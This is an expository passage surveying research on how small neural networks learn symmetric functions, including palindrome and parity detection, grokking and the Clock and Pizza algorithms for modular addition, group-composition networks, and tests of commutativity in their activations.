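Reversing any string swaps the two units, apart from the small difference between 7.1 and 7.2, because unit 1's weights read backwards are otherwise unit 2's weights. The units are therefore a pair with equal output weights, like those in the absolute-difference network. An exact swap would also need equal hidden biases. The hidden layer is very nearly equivariant under reversal but not invariant, while the output is invariant.

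The task has other symmetries, and the hidden layer does not respect all of them. For instance, swapping only the first and last digits never changes whether a string is a palindrome. For 110000, unit 1 is active with a sum of 10.6, but after the swap unit 2 is active instead, with a sum of 17.8. For 001000, unit 1 is also active, and it stays active because the swap leaves the string unchanged. No single reordering of the units matches the effect of the swap on both strings. This doesn't contradict the layerwise equivariance theorem, since the network only approximates the right answers, and only on 64 strings.

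Training used every string, so no held-out inputs remain to test whether the network is a lookup table. The weights rule this out, because there are only 17, counting biases, and the network uses them to compare mirrored positions instead of storing strings.

### How typical the solution is

*Learning Internal Representations by Error Propagation* (Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams, 1985), an earlier and longer account, gives a different solution to the same problem. The weights are about 3.2, 6.3 and 12.6, with the largest on the middle pair instead of the outer one. Rumelhart and colleagues were surprised that two hidden units were enough for strings of any length they tried. But if the weights keep doubling with each extra pair, a string of 40 digits needs a largest weight about half a million times the smallest. Minsky and Papert had made a similar complaint about parity.

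A modern rerun, cybertronai's *6-bit symmetry / palindrome detection*, trained the network from 30 sets of random weights, with the digits coded as −1 and +1. Twenty runs reached perfect accuracy, and 17 of them had the 1:2:4 pattern, in varying order. The other ten got stuck, including four that classified every string as a non-palindrome, which is correct for 56 of the 64 strings. At least with these settings, successful runs usually find the famous weights.

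The same method produced quite different hidden layers on other symmetric tasks. For parity, Rumelhart and colleagues found that the hidden units learned to count the active inputs. In the simplest version, one unit switches on when at least one input is active, another when at least two are, and so on. Their output weights alternate between +1 and −1, so three active inputs give 1 − 1 + 1 = 1. Which hidden units are on depends only on the number of active inputs, so this layer is invariant under every reordering of the inputs.

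Their experiment with block letters is messier, and perhaps more instructive. A network had to tell a T from a C, each made of five squares, in any of four orientations. The network was convolutional, with a filter covering 3 × 3 patches, so shifts were built in but it had to learn rotations. Different runs found different filters:

- One had a positive centre and a negative surround. It responds to the end of the T's stem, whichever way the T is turned.
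- The most common had the same negative weight everywhere, which switches off any unit whose patch touches the letter. A T switches off 21 units and the more compact C only 20.
- Others detected vertical or diagonal bars.

The centre-surround and all-negative filters look the same after a quarter turn, so turning the letter only turns the map of hidden activations. A vertical-bar filter becomes a horizontal bar when turned, and the layer has no horizontal-bar filter. The network with the vertical-bar filter still classified all eight training patterns correctly.

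### Boltzmann machines

In *Learning Symmetry Groups with Hidden Units* (1986), Sejnowski, Kienker and Hinton trained Boltzmann machines to recognise mirror, rotational and translational symmetries in patterns. The units in these networks switch on and off at random, with probabilities that depend on their weighted inputs. Training compares how often pairs of units are on together with and without the correct answer supplied.

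A perceptron that weighs each pixel separately cannot detect symmetry, which depends on whether each pixel matches its partner. A single pixel's value is no evidence of this, and the type of symmetry determines which pixel is the partner. The hidden units became detectors for such combinations of pixels. This result was important at the time because it showed that a learning rule could find these detectors, whereas a designer had to choose Minsky and Papert's fixed predicates.

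### Baxter's shared representations

In the doctoral thesis *Learning Internal Representations*, Baxter (1994) trained networks on several symmetric functions at once. The functions shared the early layers, which Baxter calls the representation, and each had its own small output network.

One experiment used functions of ten binary variables whose value depends only on how many variables are 1. The inputs had between one and four 1s, which allows 14 such functions, excluding the two constant ones. All the functions shared a representation layer of three units. After successful training, its activations changed by no more than about 1% when the inputs were reordered. The layer mapped the four possible counts to four corners of a cube, placed so that a plane could separate any group of them from the rest. The shared layer had to make the counts separable in this way because each output network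 was a single unit, which can only separate its inputs with a plane. No more than five functions had to be sampled before the representation was good enough for all 14.

The other experiment used a ring of ten pixels showing an object of one to four adjacent active pixels, and the functions could not depend on the object's position. The representation had a hidden layer of three units followed by two output units. In a typical successful case, the two output units were again invariant to within about 1%. Baxter reports that the hidden layer was also invariant for objects of two, three and four pixels, but had four different sets of activations for the one-pixel object, depending on its position.

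In the printed weights, one hidden unit has weights between 5.3 and 6.0 on every pixel and a bias of −16.8, so it is off for one or two pixels, about half on for three and fully on for four. Another has a bias of 10.5 and negative weights, and it responds only to the one-pixel object. Its weights are uneven, so its activation is above 0.7 at most positions but only 0.07 at the pixel with a weight of −13.1. At that pixel the remaining hidden unit, which is usually almost off, has an activation of 0.79. Either unit alone pushes both output units to nearly zero, so the network's output is nearly the same wherever the single pixel is.

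The weights also suggest that the counting unit is only roughly invariant for the three-pixel object, since its activation ranges from about 0.40 to 0.62 as the object moves around the ring. The hidden layer is not equivariant either, because shifting the object does more than reorder the units' activations. A reordering of three units that returns to the start after ten shifts could produce at most two different sets of activations for one object, and this layer produces four. The hidden layer is therefore neither invariant nor equivariant, even though a later layer is almost perfectly invariant.

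Training on many functions mattered because a single function does not require the network to distinguish all the objects. In one run on a single function, the representation separated the three-pixel and four-pixel objects but put the one-pixel and two-pixel objects in the same place. A layer can achieve invariance just by discarding information.

### Starting from a symmetric network

Nachum and Yehudayoff (2019), in *On Symmetry and Initialization for Neural Networks*, study yes-or-no functions of n binary inputs that depend only on the number of active inputs, such as parity and majority (whether more than half are active). For any such function, they give an explicit network with 2n + 3 sigmoid units or 4n + 3 ReLU units.

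The building block for the sigmoid version is a bump that is high at one count and low at all others. If t is the number of active inputs and σ is the sigmoid, the bump at count i is

σ(5(t − i + 0.5)) + σ(5(i + 0.5 − t)) − 1

The bump for count i equals about 0.85 when t, the number of active inputs, is i. The network computes a symmetric function by adding the bumps for every count where the answer is yes, subtracting 0.5 and taking the sign. For parity with three inputs, these are the bumps at 1 and 3. Their sum is 0.85 with one active input and 0.15 with two, so the sign is correct in both cases. Every hidden unit depends only on t, so the hidden layer doesn't change when the inputs are reordered.

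Training may not find such weights, even though they exist. Nachum and Yehudayoff prove that it succeeds from a particular initialization, in which each hidden ReLU unit gives all n inputs the same weight, either +1 or −1, and the units differ in their biases. The 2^n possible inputs then produce only n + 1 different sets of hidden activations. Starting from this initialization, ordinary gradient descent learns any function in the class from a number of examples roughly proportional to n, even though the network has on the order of n² weights.

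The proof depends on the hidden layer's weights barely changing during training. Each training step adds a multiple of the current input to a hidden unit's incoming weights, which changes only the weights of the active inputs and so makes the weights less symmetric. With steps as small as 1/n⁶, this loss of symmetry is too small to affect the answer. In experiments with 30 inputs, much larger steps reduced the training error faster, but the networks stopped generalising. The network therefore started with its invariance rather than learning it.

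When started from random weights, networks trained on the parity of 20 inputs fitted small training sets but did badly on other inputs. With larger training sets, they struggled to fit even the training examples. The same happened with a randomly chosen symmetric function. Nachum and Yehudayoff left the reason as an open question.

Whether a network learns parity efficiently can depend on how its random initial weights are drawn. *Learning High-Degree Parities* (Abbe, Cornacchia and colleagues, 2024) proves that a two-layer ReLU network can efficiently learn the parity of all d inputs if its hidden weights start as random choices of +1 and −1. If the weights are instead drawn from a Gaussian (bell-curve) distribution, noisy gradient descent with one particular loss function does no better than guessing in any reasonable time. The network can still learn efficiently when small Gaussian noise,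 of size about 1/d, is added to the ±1 weights.

A short calculation suggests why ±1 weights are special for parity. Suppose the d inputs are also coded as ±1, and a unit's weights disagree with the input in m positions. The weighted sum is d − 2m, which determines m. Whether m is even or odd gives the parity of the input, up to a sign fixed by the unit's weights. Each unit's sum is therefore enough to determine the parity, which is harder to recover from the sum when the weights are Gaussian.

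This network also shows that a symmetric answer need not come from symmetric units. In one version of the theorem, training changes only the output weights, so the hidden weights stay random, but the sign of the output is still correct for every input. Swapping two inputs would simply exchange hidden units only if every unit whose weights on those inputs differ had a partner with the two weights swapped. Nearly all these partners are missing, because d = 50 inputs allow about 10^15 patterns of signs, while the theorem needs a number of units that grows like d⁴, which is in the millions here.

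### From six inputs to large networks

Networks small enough to read by hand show that gradient descent can find paired units, counters and a mixture of the two without having them built in. Reading the weights is enough to rule out a lookup table. These networks also give later researchers specific structures to look for, such as pairs of units with opposite weights.

Small networks with readable hidden units are poor evidence of what is common in neural networks. Rumelhart and colleagues warned in 1985 that easily interpreted hidden units were the exception, especially in networks with more units than the task requires, and that the pattern of activity across many units is usually what matters. Modern networks nearly always have more units than they need. The mirror detector had the bare minimum, which left little room for a solution that was harder to interpret.

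A solution for six inputs may not scale up either. The 1986 detector compares fixed positions around a fixed centre, so it doesn't work when the axis of symmetry moves or the matching parts are further apart. *Symmetry Perception by Deep Networks* (2021) tested deep networks on images with this kind of variation, including wider central bands than any in the training set. People shown a few labelled examples, with no mention of symmetry, classified the test images almost perfectly. Purely feed-forward networks, in which signals pass once from input to output, were inadequate for learning the general rule. Networks with recurrent connections, which feed activations back into the network, did better.

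## Reverse-engineered networks for modular addition and other group operations

Modular addition is the symmetric function that researchers have studied most closely in neural networks. The sum a + b mod p is the remainder when a + b is divided by p, so 5 + 6 = 4 mod 7. The networks have hundreds of hidden units, too many to interpret weight by weight, but their activations follow simple formulas.

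### The task, and the delay before generalisation

Power, Burda and colleagues (2022), in *Grokking*, trained small transformers on part of a table of answers and tested them on the rest. Each number was represented as an arbitrary symbol with its own embedding, a list of values that training adjusts. The symbols didn't indicate that 5 comes after 4, so the network had to learn how they relate from the answers alone.

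"Grokking: Generalization Beyond Overfitting on Small Algorithmic Datasets" introduced the term grokking for a delayed jump in a network's accuracy on held-out examples. In the paper's clearest example, a network trained on half the table for division mod 97 fitted its training examples within 1,000 steps but took close to a million to get the held-out ones right. Using less data made the delay much longer. For networks trained on 25–30% of the table for composing permutations of five objects, removing another 1% increased the training needed to get held-out entries right by 40–50%.

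Power and colleagues also compared symmetric operations with similar ones that depend on the order of the inputs. Networks tended to need less of the table to learn x + y, x·y and x² + xy + y² than to learn x − y, x/y and x² + xy + y² + x. They suspected that this was partly due to the architecture, because a transformer can learn a symmetric function by ignoring positions. Subtraction supports this explanation. It is addition with the second number relabelled, and it has a symmetry of its own, since a − b stays the same when (a, b) becomes (−b, −a). But a network can't capture that symmetry just by ignoring positions.

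Ignoring order is also not enough to complete the table. If the training set is a random 30% of the pairs, it contains the mirror images of only about 30% of the held-out pairs. A network that memorised its examples and applied the swap would have to guess the other 70%.

The rest has to come from a larger symmetry. The answer also stays the same when a goes up by 1 and b goes down by 1. *Breaking Data Symmetry is Needed For Generalization in Feature Learning Kernels* (Tomàs, Mallinar and Belkin, 2026) shows that these shifts and the swap form a group of 2p transformations. The orbit of a pair under this group contains every pair with the same sum.

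### The Fourier algorithm

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, worked out how a one-layer transformer with 512 hidden units adds numbers mod 113 after training on 30% of the pairs. The algorithm has four steps:

1. The embedding places each number on a circle. The number a becomes the point (cos(wa), sin(wa)), where w = 2πk/p and the whole number k is the frequency. The network uses several frequencies, each with its own circle.
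2. The attention and hidden layers multiply these values and combine the products into cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)·cos(wb) − sin(wa)·sin(wb) and sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa)·cos(wb) + cos(wa)·sin(wb).
3. The output layer turns these two values into a score, or logit, for every candidate answer c. The score is cos(w(a + b − c)), which is largest when c is the correct answer.
4. The scores for the different frequencies add up, and the candidate with the highest total wins.

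Here is step 2 for p = 7 and k = 1, with three pairs whose sum is 4 mod 7:

| | (1, 3) | (3, 1) | (5, 6) |
|---|---|---|---|
| cos(wa)·cos(wb) | −0.562 | −0.562 | −0.139 |
| sin(wa)·sin(wb) | 0.339 | 0.339 | 0.762 |
| **cos(w(a + b))** | **−0.901** | **−0.901** | **−0.901** |
| sin(wa)·cos(wb) | −0.704 | 0.271 | −0.608 |
| cos(wa)·sin(wb) | 0.271 | −0.704 | 0.174 |
| **sin(w(a + b))** | **−0.434** | **−0.434** | **−0.434** |

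Swapping 1 and 3 exchanges the two products in the sine formula and leaves their sum unchanged. After step 2 the network has only functions of a + b, which take the same values on (1, 3), (3, 1) and (5, 6).

The correct answer, 4, then scores 1, its neighbours 3 and 5 score 0.623, and the other candidates score less than zero. Adding the scores from frequencies 1, 2 and 3 widens the gap, giving the correct answer 3 and every other candidate −0.5. Combining frequencies matters more for larger tables. With p = 113 and frequency 14 alone, an answer that is off by 8 scores 0.998, almost as much as the correct one, but frequency 35 gives that same wrong answer −0.990.

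Nanda and colleagues' network used five frequencies. Removing any one of them from the output raised the error sharply, while removing everything except the five reduced it by 70%. Keeping only the ten directions in the hidden layer that should carry the cosines and sines halved the error, and removing those directions made the network worse than uniform guessing. Four more training runs produced the same algorithm with other frequencies. These interventions, together with the accuracy on held-out pairs, rule out a lookup table.

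The waves are the Fourier transform of the group of shifts, the same structure that Marchetti and colleagues derive for certain invariant networks. The circuit that uses these waves formed between about 1,400 and 9,400 passes through the training data, while test error stayed flat. Test error fell only afterwards, as weight decay (the steady shrinking of all the weights) removed what the network had memorised.

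### Where the order disappears

This network loses order information in the attention layer, before the hidden units. Attention mixes the embeddings of the two inputs, a and b. Each attention head has a lookup table C with one value per number. Nanda and colleagues found that the weight on a is close to σ(C[a] − C[b]), where σ is the sigmoid, and the rest of the weight goes to b.

If C[3] is greater than C[1] by 1, then 3 gets a weight of 0.73 and 1 gets 0.27, whichever comes first. The mixture is therefore the same for (1, 3) and (3, 1), and so is everything the hidden units compute from it.

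This invariance is approximate, because each position also has its own learned vector, which the network doesn't have to ignore. The fitted coefficients suggest that the network nearly ignores these vectors. In the hidden-layer directions that carry sin(w(a + b)), the coefficients of the two products exchanged by swapping a and b agree to three digits at all five frequencies. At frequency 52, for example, both are 64.5.

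The cosine directions are less exact. At frequency 52 the network computes 60.5·cos(wa)·cos(wb) − 65.5·sin(wa)·sin(wb), which equals 63.0·cos(w(a + b)) − 2.5·cos(w(a − b)). The unwanted second term depends on the size of the difference between a and b but not on their order, so the swap symmetry holds more precisely in this network than the shift symmetry.

### The Clock and the Pizza

In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) named this algorithm the Clock because it adds angles the way a clock adds hours. They then trained a similar transformer, with p = 59 and attention weights fixed at a constant value. Fixed weights cannot multiply one embedding by another, and this network seemed to use a different method, which they named the Pizza.

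The Pizza algorithm also starts with numbers on a circle, but it averages the two points. For (1, 3) with p = 7 and k = 1, the average is (−0.139, 0.608). In general, the average of the points for a and b lies on a line through the centre at angle w(a + b)/2, at a distance of |cos(w(a − b)/2)| from the centre. Pairs with the same sum fall on the same line, though some are on opposite sides of the centre. The region closest to each line is a pair of opposite slices, which gives the algorithm its name.

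The network has to treat opposite sides alike, and absolute values do that. If the average is (x, y), then |x| − |y| is roughly cos(w(a + b)) times the distance from the centre, because |cos t| − |sin t| is close to cos 2t. Two ReLU units can compute each absolute value, as in the earlier example of |x|. A similar formula gives the sine, and the score for a candidate c becomes

|cos(w(a − b)/2)| · cos(w(a + b − c))

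The first factor is absent from the Clock's score. It changes the score of the correct answer for pairs that have the same sum:

| Pair with sum 4 mod 7 | Clock | Pizza |
|---|---|---|
| (2, 2) | 1 | 1 |
| (5, 6) | 1 | 0.90 |
| (1, 3) or (3, 1) | 1 | 0.62 |
| (0, 4) or (4, 0) | 1 | 0.22 |

Both algorithms give the same scores when the inputs are swapped, but only the Clock's scores also stay the same under the shifts. The Pizza is weak when the two numbers lie on nearly opposite sides of the circle, because their average is then close to the centre, so it needs several circles. The constant-attention network got 32.8% of all pairs right with one circle, 91.4% with three and 100% with six. On isolated circles, the Pizza formula explained about 99% of the variation in the network's scores, compared with 75% for the Clock formula.

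### Gradient symmetricity

Zhong and colleagues defined gradient symmetricity to tell the two algorithms apart automatically. For inputs a and b and a candidate answer c, they compute the gradient of c's score with respect to the embedding of a and with respect to the embedding of b. Gradient symmetricity is the cosine similarity between these two gradients, averaged over many triples (a, b, c). It was 99.37% for the constant-attention network and 33.36% for the one with ordinary attention.

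A network can have low gradient symmetricity even if its output doesn't depend on input order. Gradient symmetricity compares the responses to x and y at the same point, whereas symmetry only requires the response to x at (3, 1) to match the response to y at (1, 3). For example, x·y is symmetric, but at (3, 1) a small increase in x raises the product by the same amount, while an equal increase in y raises it by three times as much. The two responses always match if the network depends only on the sum of the two embeddings, which is a much stronger condition than symmetry.

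For a Clock with one frequency, the gradient for a is a unit vector at angle w(c − b), and the gradient for b is a unit vector at angle w(c − a). Their cosine similarity is cos(w(a − b)), which averages to 0 over all pairs. A perfect Clock therefore has a gradient symmetricity of 0, although swapping its inputs never changes its output. By this standard, 33.36% is an intermediate value.

Zhong and colleagues also measured distance irrelevance, which is low when the correct answer's score depends mainly on a − b. It was 0.17 for the constant-attention network and 0.85 for the ordinary one. As they gradually turned attention on, trained networks switched from Pizza-like to Clock-like values, and wider networks needed more attention to switch. These comparisons cover only networks whose embeddings formed circles, about a third of the one-layer transformers they trained. The other networks' embeddings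 formed lines or more complicated curves.

### Two algorithms or one?

The case for two algorithms has since weakened. Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the Geometry and Topology of Representations*, which appeared at the ICLR conference in 2026, argue that constant and trained attention lead to the same algorithm. Instead of looking at outputs, they examined what enters the hidden units. In nearly all cases, the input to a first-layer unit is close to

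cos(wa + φ) + cos(wb + φ′)

The phases φ and φ′ set where each wave peaks. The unit's output depends on the order of the two numbers if the phases differ, but not if they are equal.

The phases also explain how one mechanism can produce both patterns of scores. To keep the algebra simple, suppose each unit squares its input instead of applying a ReLU. Squaring creates the product 2·cos(wa + φ)·cos(wb + φ′), which contains the useful term cos(w(a + b) + φ + φ′). Now add up many units with evenly spread phases, and give each one an output weight of cos(wc + φ + φ′) for candidate c:

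- If φ = φ′ in every unit, the total is proportional to cos²(w(a − b)/2) · cos(w(a + b − c)). This is the Pizza's score with a square in place of the absolute value.
- If φ and φ′ vary independently, every term that depends on a − b cancels, and the total is proportional to cos(w(a + b − c)), the Clock's score.

Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues trained 703 networks of each of four types and located the input pair that activated each unit most. A unit with equal phases peaks where a = b. In both kinds of transformer, the peaks clustered along this diagonal, much as they did in the network that adds the embeddings. Only the network that receives the two embeddings side by side had widely spread peaks. The most telling check used the models that Zhong and colleagues had published. In the one described as a Clock, two dimensions captured over 99% of the variation in what one group of hidden units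 received, and the points formed the same disc as in the Pizza.

| How the network combines the embeddings | Typical phases | Order information in the first hidden layer |
|---|---|---|
| Adds them | Equal | None |
| Constant attention | Nearly equal | Little |
| Trained attention | Nearly equal | Little |
| Places them side by side | Different | Present; later stages remove it |

In the side-by-side network, swapping the inputs turns a unit with phases (φ, φ′) into one with phases (φ′, φ). The two units form a pair if the layer contains both, but the architecture doesn't guarantee that it does. This network matches the Clock's scores most closely, since its activity hardly depends on a − b.

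When Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues recomputed gradient symmetricity over all triples, the distributions for the two kinds of transformer overlapped but still differed markedly. Some units in the transformers with trained attention also received the more Clock-like term that depends directly on a + b. It is therefore somewhat too strong to say that both kinds use the same algorithm, though the evidence fits a difference of degree better than two separate algorithms. Either way, most of the order information is lost before the hidden units act.

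### How training finds the symmetry

Hwang and Park (2026), in *Intrinsic Task Symmetry Drives Generalization in Algorithmic Tasks*, propose that acquiring the task's symmetries ends the grokking delay. They measured how far a network's predictions violated two rules of addition, a + b = b + a and (a + b) + c = a + (b + c). Across 20 training runs per task, the runs that reached perfect test accuracy were exactly those whose violation dropped below a certain level. The circles in the embeddings usually became visible later.

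The correlation is weak evidence on its own, because any network that gets every answer right satisfies both rules. The intervention is better evidence, since adding a penalty for breaking the rules made networks generalise sooner, by up to a factor of 100 in a setting without weight decay. But the penalty adds information missing from the labels by linking the answers for related pairs. Because the penalty acts on the predictions, the result also does not show how the hidden layers represent the symmetry.

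A kernel method predicts from the similarity between a new input and the training examples. If the similarity measure is fixed and each number is an arbitrary symbol, the method cannot discover relations between the numbers. Two pairs count as similar only when they share a number in the same position, so the method treats (1, 3) and (2, 2) as unrelated even though both sum to 4.

When a fixed Gaussian kernel, a standard similarity measure that falls off with distance, is trained on the whole addition table except one entry, it gives the correct answer for that entry the lowest score of all p candidates. This follows from the kernel formula, because the other entries in the same row and column include every answer except the correct one. A neural network whose hidden features barely change during training behaves much like a fixed kernel, which is one explanation for why networks memorise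 first.

Tomàs and colleagues studied kernels that can adjust their similarity measure between rounds of fitting. When trained on a random half of the addition table modulo 61, these kernels learn modular addition perfectly. But when the training set contained every pair except the doubles (a, a), accuracy on the doubles was 0%. Moving one random pair out of this training set raised test accuracy to 98% with a Gaussian kernel. Removing (a, b) together with (b, a) did not help, however many such couples they removed.

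Their explanation is that a training set closed under the swap keeps the kernel restricted to that symmetry. The swap does not help with doubles, because it leaves them unchanged. They also found that a kernel initialised with a smaller part of the symmetry group generalised only within the orbits of that part. These experiments do not test whether neural networks are restricted in the same way.

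### Multiplication, and operations where order matters

Multiplication mod p is also symmetric, and for nonzero numbers it is equivalent to adding exponents. Mod 7, for example, every nonzero number is a power of 3, so 2 = 3² and 6 = 3³. Multiplying 2 by 6 adds the exponents to give 3⁵, which is 5 mod 7. These exponents are called discrete logarithms.

Earlier work had found that networks trained on multiplication used nearly all frequencies, which looked like a messier algorithm. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) attributes this appearance to the method of analysis. When the numbers are ordered by their discrete logarithms, a transformer trained on multiplication mod 113 has a sparse set of frequencies. A hidden layer can therefore look disorganised because the researcher has analysed it using the wrong group.

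Unlike modular addition, composing two permutations a and b generally depends on their order, so swapping them is no longer a symmetry. The counterpart of the shifts is still a symmetry, because for any permutation g, the pair (ag, g⁻¹b) has the same product as (a, b), with g and its inverse cancelling.

Waves on a circle are not enough to represent non-commutative groups, because adding angles gives the same result in either order. Matrix products can depend on order, and an irrep of such a group assigns each element a matrix ρ(a) such that ρ(a)·ρ(b) = ρ(ab). *A Toy Model of Universality* (Chughtai, Chan and Nanda, 2023) proposed that networks use these matrices as the Clock uses cosines and sines. In this account, the network computes ρ(ab) and scores each candidate c by the trace (the sum of the diagonal entries) of ρ(c⁻¹ab), which is largest when c = ab.

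Stander, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, described a different algorithm in networks trained on the same kind of task. They found hidden units that respond to cosets, the equal-sized blocks into which a subgroup divides the group. For permutations of five objects, one block contains all the permutations that send object 5 to position 3. A network can determine whether ab is in this block by checking whether b sends 5 to the position that a sends to 3.

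The irrep and coset descriptions overlap. Permutations of five objects have an irrep of 4 × 4 matrices, in which the trace of ρ(c⁻¹ab) equals the number of objects that c and ab send to the same place, minus 1. The correct answer scores 4, and an answer with two objects exchanged scores 2. Counting those agreements is a series of coset tests, so the same score fits both descriptions, and evidence for one is not automatically evidence against the other.

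Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, combined ideas from both accounts into a fuller description and tested it with compact proofs. A compact proof uses an explanation of a network to calculate a guaranteed minimum accuracy with less work than running the network on every input. If the explanation leaves out something important, the guarantee is weak. For permutations of five objects, proofs based on the new description guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the trained networks, about three times faster than checking every pair. The description may still miss part of the computation in the other 55%. Proofs based on either earlier explanation alone gave no useful guarantee. The paper also found that the networks are approximately equivariant in each input separately.

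Theory now explains part of this structure. *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proves that, for any finite group, training from a random start almost surely drives each hidden unit towards a single irrep. The weights within that irrep also reduce to a rank-one matrix, the simplest kind. The proof covers two-layer networks with squared activations trained on the complete table, so it explains which features emerge but not why networks generalise to entries missing from training.

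### When the embedding merges too many inputs

A network can also learn an invariance that the task does not have. Every permutation is even or odd, according to the number of pairwise swaps needed to produce it. The sign irrep of the permutation group maps even permutations to +1 and odd ones to −1. An embedding that contains only this irrep merges the 120 permutations of five objects into two sets of 60. Composing an input with any even permutation other than the identity changes the correct answer but not the input's embedding.

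No later layer can recover the lost information. For example, if the embedding preserves only whether a and b are even or odd, the network can determine whether ab is even or odd, but 60 permutations remain equally likely, so its accuracy over the full table cannot exceed 1 in 60. *Grokking as a Subspace Search* (Jeong, Kim and Hwang, 2026) proves a general version of this limit. For group multiplication, the maximum accuracy is 1 divided by the number of elements that the embedding cannot distinguish from the identity, the element that changes nothing.

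The same thing can happen in modular addition when the modulus is not prime. In addition mod 6, frequency 2 places 0 and 3 at the same point, so a network with only that frequency can get at most half the addition table right. With a prime modulus, every nonzero frequency places each number at a different point.

Jeong and colleagues tested the limit by restricting the embeddings of 163 networks across 17 groups. Where the restriction merged inputs, final accuracy was within 3% of the predicted limit on average. In one test on permutations of five objects, they removed every irrep that distinguishes all the elements. In all ten runs, the network got exactly 149 of 8,640 test pairs right, a number they could calculate in advance from the train-test split.

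They then did the reverse and confined the embeddings to the smallest complete irrep that distinguishes all the elements, which occupies 16 of the 120 input dimensions. The typical time to generalise fell from 64,050 steps to 150, and networks got the test pairs right before they had fitted all the training pairs. A random choice of 16 dimensions did not work, so the benefit did not come simply from having fewer dimensions.

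Unrestricted networks seem to learn the wrong invariance for much of the delay. After 10,000 steps, the sign irrep accounted for 96% of the structured part of their output, although it cannot solve the task. The useful irrep overtook it only near the end of the delay. To test whether this contributed to the delay, Jeong and colleagues paused training at step 5,000, rotated the embeddings towards the useful irrep and resumed. The networks then generalised 2.4 times sooner, compared with 1.1 times for an equally large rotation in a random direction.

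## Comparing the activations for a + b and b + a

Reverse-engineering a network takes a lot of work, but researchers can look for one particular symmetry more easily by giving the network both orders of the same sum and comparing its answers and hidden activations. Kvinge and colleagues devised several tests of this kind and applied them to multilayer perceptrons and small transformers that they had trained on group operations. Their commutativity results come from the networks trained on modular addition, the only commutative operation they used, meaning that a + b always equals b + a.

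The published graphs cover five transformers that learned addition modulo 100 from different random starting weights. Each had four attention layers and four ordinary hidden layers, and was trained on 80% of the 10,000 ordered pairs.

### Two measures and a control

Symmetric consistency compares answers. Let f(a, b) be the network's answer for a + b, and let S be the set of couples (a, b) and (b, a) with both orders in the test set. Then

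symmetric consistency = (number of couples in S with f(a, b) = f(b, a)) / (number of couples in S)

Matching answers to a + b and b + a count as agreement even if both are wrong. If a random 20% of inputs are held out for testing, about 4% of unordered pairs, or roughly 200, have both orders in the test set. The network has trained on neither order of these pairs, so it can't recall the answer for one order and reuse it for the other.

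Symmetric representational similarity compares activations. If v(a, b) is the list of activations at some layer, the measure is the average cosine similarity over the same couples:

symmetric representational similarity = average over S of Sim(v(a, b), v(b, a))

Kvinge and colleagues also computed both measures for unrelated pairs with the same sum, such as 12 + 30 and 40 + 2. This equal-value control tests whether the activations for 12 + 30 and 30 + 12 are similar only because both sums equal 42.

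### Why a high score can mean nothing

The complete lookup table described earlier has a symmetric consistency of 1, like any network that is always right. An untrained network that answers 7 to everything also scores 1, although it gets only 1% of the sums right. Both score 1 on equal-value consistency too, so neither has a gap between the two measures.

Even an imperfect network must have high symmetric consistency if its accuracy is high, because two answers to the same sum can differ only if at least one is wrong. If a network gets a fraction p of the answers in S right, at most a fraction 2(1 − p) of the couples contain an error, so symmetric consistency is at least 2p − 1. At 95% accuracy, for example, it is at least 90%. The measure is therefore most informative in the middle of training, when the network gives varied answers and still gets many of them wrong.

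### Consistency during training

In the first few passes through the data, the transformers gave the same wrong answer to nearly every sum, so symmetric consistency and equal-value consistency were both high. Both then fell as the answers became more varied, but equal-value consistency fell much further. Later, both rose to nearly 1 as test accuracy approached 100%, and symmetric consistency rose faster.

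Kvinge and colleagues suggest that the networks may use one mechanism to give a + b and b + a the same answer and another to match all pairs with the same sum. They regard the first mechanism as evidence of a concept of commutativity. In well-trained networks, activations were more similar for swapped pairs than for other pairs with the same sum, which is consistent with this suggestion.

But a transformer's activations for 12 + 30 and 30 + 12 can be similar before it learns anything about addition, because the two inputs have the same embeddings apart from position. The equal-value pairs have no numbers in common, because if 12 + 30 and 12 + d have the same sum modulo 100, d must be 30. The control therefore rules out the shared answer as an explanation for the gap, but the shared numbers could still explain it.

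Kvinge and colleagues acknowledge that transformers are better suited to commutativity by design. Their multilayer perceptrons provide a fairer test, because swapped pairs start with no advantage over other pairs with the same sum. These networks take one-hot inputs, so the input for 12 + 30 has a cosine similarity of 0 with the inputs for both 30 + 12 and 40 + 2. The paper's conclusion covers both architectures, but its graphs of commutativity show only transformers.

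### A number missing from training

In a harder test, Kvinge and colleagues chose one number and removed every sum containing it from the training set. For addition modulo 100, this removes 199 of the 10,000 pairs. A person who saw an unfamiliar symbol x would not know the value of x + 5, but would know that it equals 5 + x. Similarly, a network could give the same answer for both sums even if that answer were wrong.

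Symmetric consistency on these sums fell early in training, as before, but did not recover. It stayed above 1%, the rate at which two independent random guesses would agree. This is only weak evidence of symmetry, because if a network chose evenly among just ten answers whenever the missing number appeared, unrelated answers would agree 10% of the time.

A transformer that completely ignored position would score 1 on this test, whatever answers it gave. These transformers did not, so they had not learned to ignore position completely. At least part of their commutativity on familiar numbers must depend on having trained with those numbers.

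### The identity element

The same networks showed no sign of having learned that adding 0 changes nothing. Accuracy on sums containing 0 never jumped ahead of accuracy on other sums, as it should have if the networks had picked up this rule at some point in training. Kvinge and colleagues also removed several numbers from training and found that none of the networks could reliably add 0 to them.

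Their explanation is that commutativity simplifies the whole table, whereas the identity rule for 0 covers only 199 of the 10,000 entries. They also could not find a way to express the identity rule as a pattern in the activations.

The second test may also have been too hard. To answer x + 0 correctly, a network must connect the input symbol for x with the output label for x. If the network has separate weights for inputs and outputs, as the multilayer perceptrons do, training does not teach it that connection for a number that never appears as an input. The commutativity test does not require this connection, because the two answers only have to match each other.

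Kvinge and colleagues conclude that their networks "appear to learn some notion of commutativity but this is not robust". They consider each piece of evidence weak on its own, and the commutativity mostly did not extend to the missing number. They also found that networks trained with identical settings could differ considerably in the algebraic structure the tests detected.

### Language models that answer both orders

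The cosine test came from an earlier study of large language models, *Probing the Limits of Mathematical World Models in LLMs* (Kvinge, Coda and colleagues, 2025). The idea was that a model treating a + b and b + a as interchangeable might have similar activations for both. The results were mixed across a range of mathematical properties. The models stored a lot of information about numbers, such as what they are divisible by, but representations that matched mathematical structure tended to be local and fragile.

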